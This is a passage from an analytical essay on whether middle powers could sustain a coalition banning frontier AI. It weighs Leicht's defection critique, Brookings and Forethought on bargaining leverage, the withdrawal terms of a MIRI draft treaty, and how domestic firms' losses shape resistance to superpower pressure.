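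Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that governments would be so committed. He sees "great rewards for defection" in the plan and calls it an impossible sell to countries with such different politics. He expects frontier developers to enlist the American government whenever a foreign rule becomes a real burden, and notes that European governments already fear retaliation. His evidence comes mostly from the AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. Those delays show how a union of governments handles ordinary regulation, but they are weaker evidence of how governments would act if they believed their survival was at stake. Leicht would reply that few governments believe this.

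Dependence on outside AI makes this pressure easier to apply, and Brookings advises middle powers to keep enough choice and bargaining power to resist it. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that if the United States refuses them frontier AI, their only credible answer is to be willing to turn to China. A coalition that barred both American and Chinese AI would give up that option. But it would also have less to lose if either country cut off access, because its members would already have stopped using that country's AI.

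The MIRI draft also makes leaving difficult. A state that withdraws has 12 months to help disable its own monitored chip clusters, and the coalition can still act against it if it then races to develop AI. These terms would matter to a country with many chips, but hardly at all to a middle power that had joined mainly to restrict imports.

The harm a ban does to a member's own firms also affects how much outside pressure the member can withstand. The insurance broker in the earlier example lost 12 products under the broadest country rule and three under a rule limited to frontier models or to products sold by racing developers. When a superpower offers to lift its tariffs if a member drops the ban, the member's own firms will also be lobbying to drop it, and more of them will do so under the broader rule.
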